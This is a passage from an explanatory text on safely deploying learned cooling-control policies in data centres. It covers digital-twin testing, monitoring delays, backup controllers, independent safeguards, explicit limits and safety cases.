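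A twin is also less useful as a test if the policy was trained in it. If the twin leaves out a hot spot behind a rack, the policy may learn to send too little air there, and the test will miss the problem for the same reason. Thomas and colleagues split their data to prevent this circularity. Engineers using a twin could keep some measurements and failure scenarios out of training, or test the policy in a second model built differently.

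*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a digital twin that serves mainly as a benchmark. It starts from a detailed model of the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It adds controls for the valves that regulate coolant flow to individual groups of servers, and replaces fixed rules with learned policies. The policy for the cooling towers is rewarded for using less power, and the policy for the servers is rewarded for lower temperatures. Neither reward sets a limit, so a high score is not evidence that a policy can stay within one.

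### Monitoring and the backup controller

Once the policy is in service, monitoring can detect some failures that earlier tests missed. A temperature alarm can respond within a minute, but a change in the average number of hot minutes per day takes longer to detect. Suppose clogged filters raise the plant's average from 3 hot minutes a day to 6, with a standard deviation of 5. The measured average would take about 11 days to be two standard errors above the old one, and by then the hall would have been too hot for about 66 minutes in total. Monitoring the cost signal also won't reveal flaws in the signal itself.

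An alarm is useful only if something can respond to it. A backup controller can take over without waiting for a person, but it must start well before the limit is reached. If the hall can warm by 0.2 degrees a minute and the backup needs 10 minutes to stop the rise, it must take over at least 2 degrees below the limit. Any delay in the sensors or chillers requires a larger margin.

The backup also takes over the plant in whatever condition the policy has left it. The old controller's good record comes mostly from states it brought about itself, so it may never have had to cool a hall with most of the chillers off. A rule against frequent switching, like the one in the Trane trials, could stop the backup from restarting a chiller, so engineers have to decide in advance whether an emergency overrides the rule. They can test the handover by putting the backup in control at planned times, first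 in mild conditions and then in harder ones.

Several safeguards can protect a system much better than one if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose a safety filter and a backup controller each miss 10% of dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous situations get past both. If every failure comes from a temperature sensor they share, 10% still get past both. In that case, adding a second sensor may help more than adding a third piece of software.

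### Why set a limit without a guarantee?

A constraint is useful even when neither a theorem nor a trial can guarantee that the policy will meet it. The engineers know from the limit what to test for, and the operator has a number to compare with the plant's log, which a fixed penalty would not provide. If the logged average is 7 hot minutes a day against a limit of 4, the engineers know to check the cost estimates, the sensors and any changes to the plant.

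A written limit also lets someone outside the project examine the claim of safety. Companies in other safety-critical industries present such claims as safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the plant, the safety case would have to include why the limit is 4, how the sensors measure it, which conditions the trials covered, and what happens when the policy fails. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes working towards such cases for the company's own training runs. Its guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

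Operators have reason to ask for this kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make data-centre decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the fall largely to growing awareness that AI can introduce new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to inspect. An auditor can compare the temperature log with an explicit limit and check the sensors without understanding the neural network, although the limit doesn't make the policy's decisions easier to understand.
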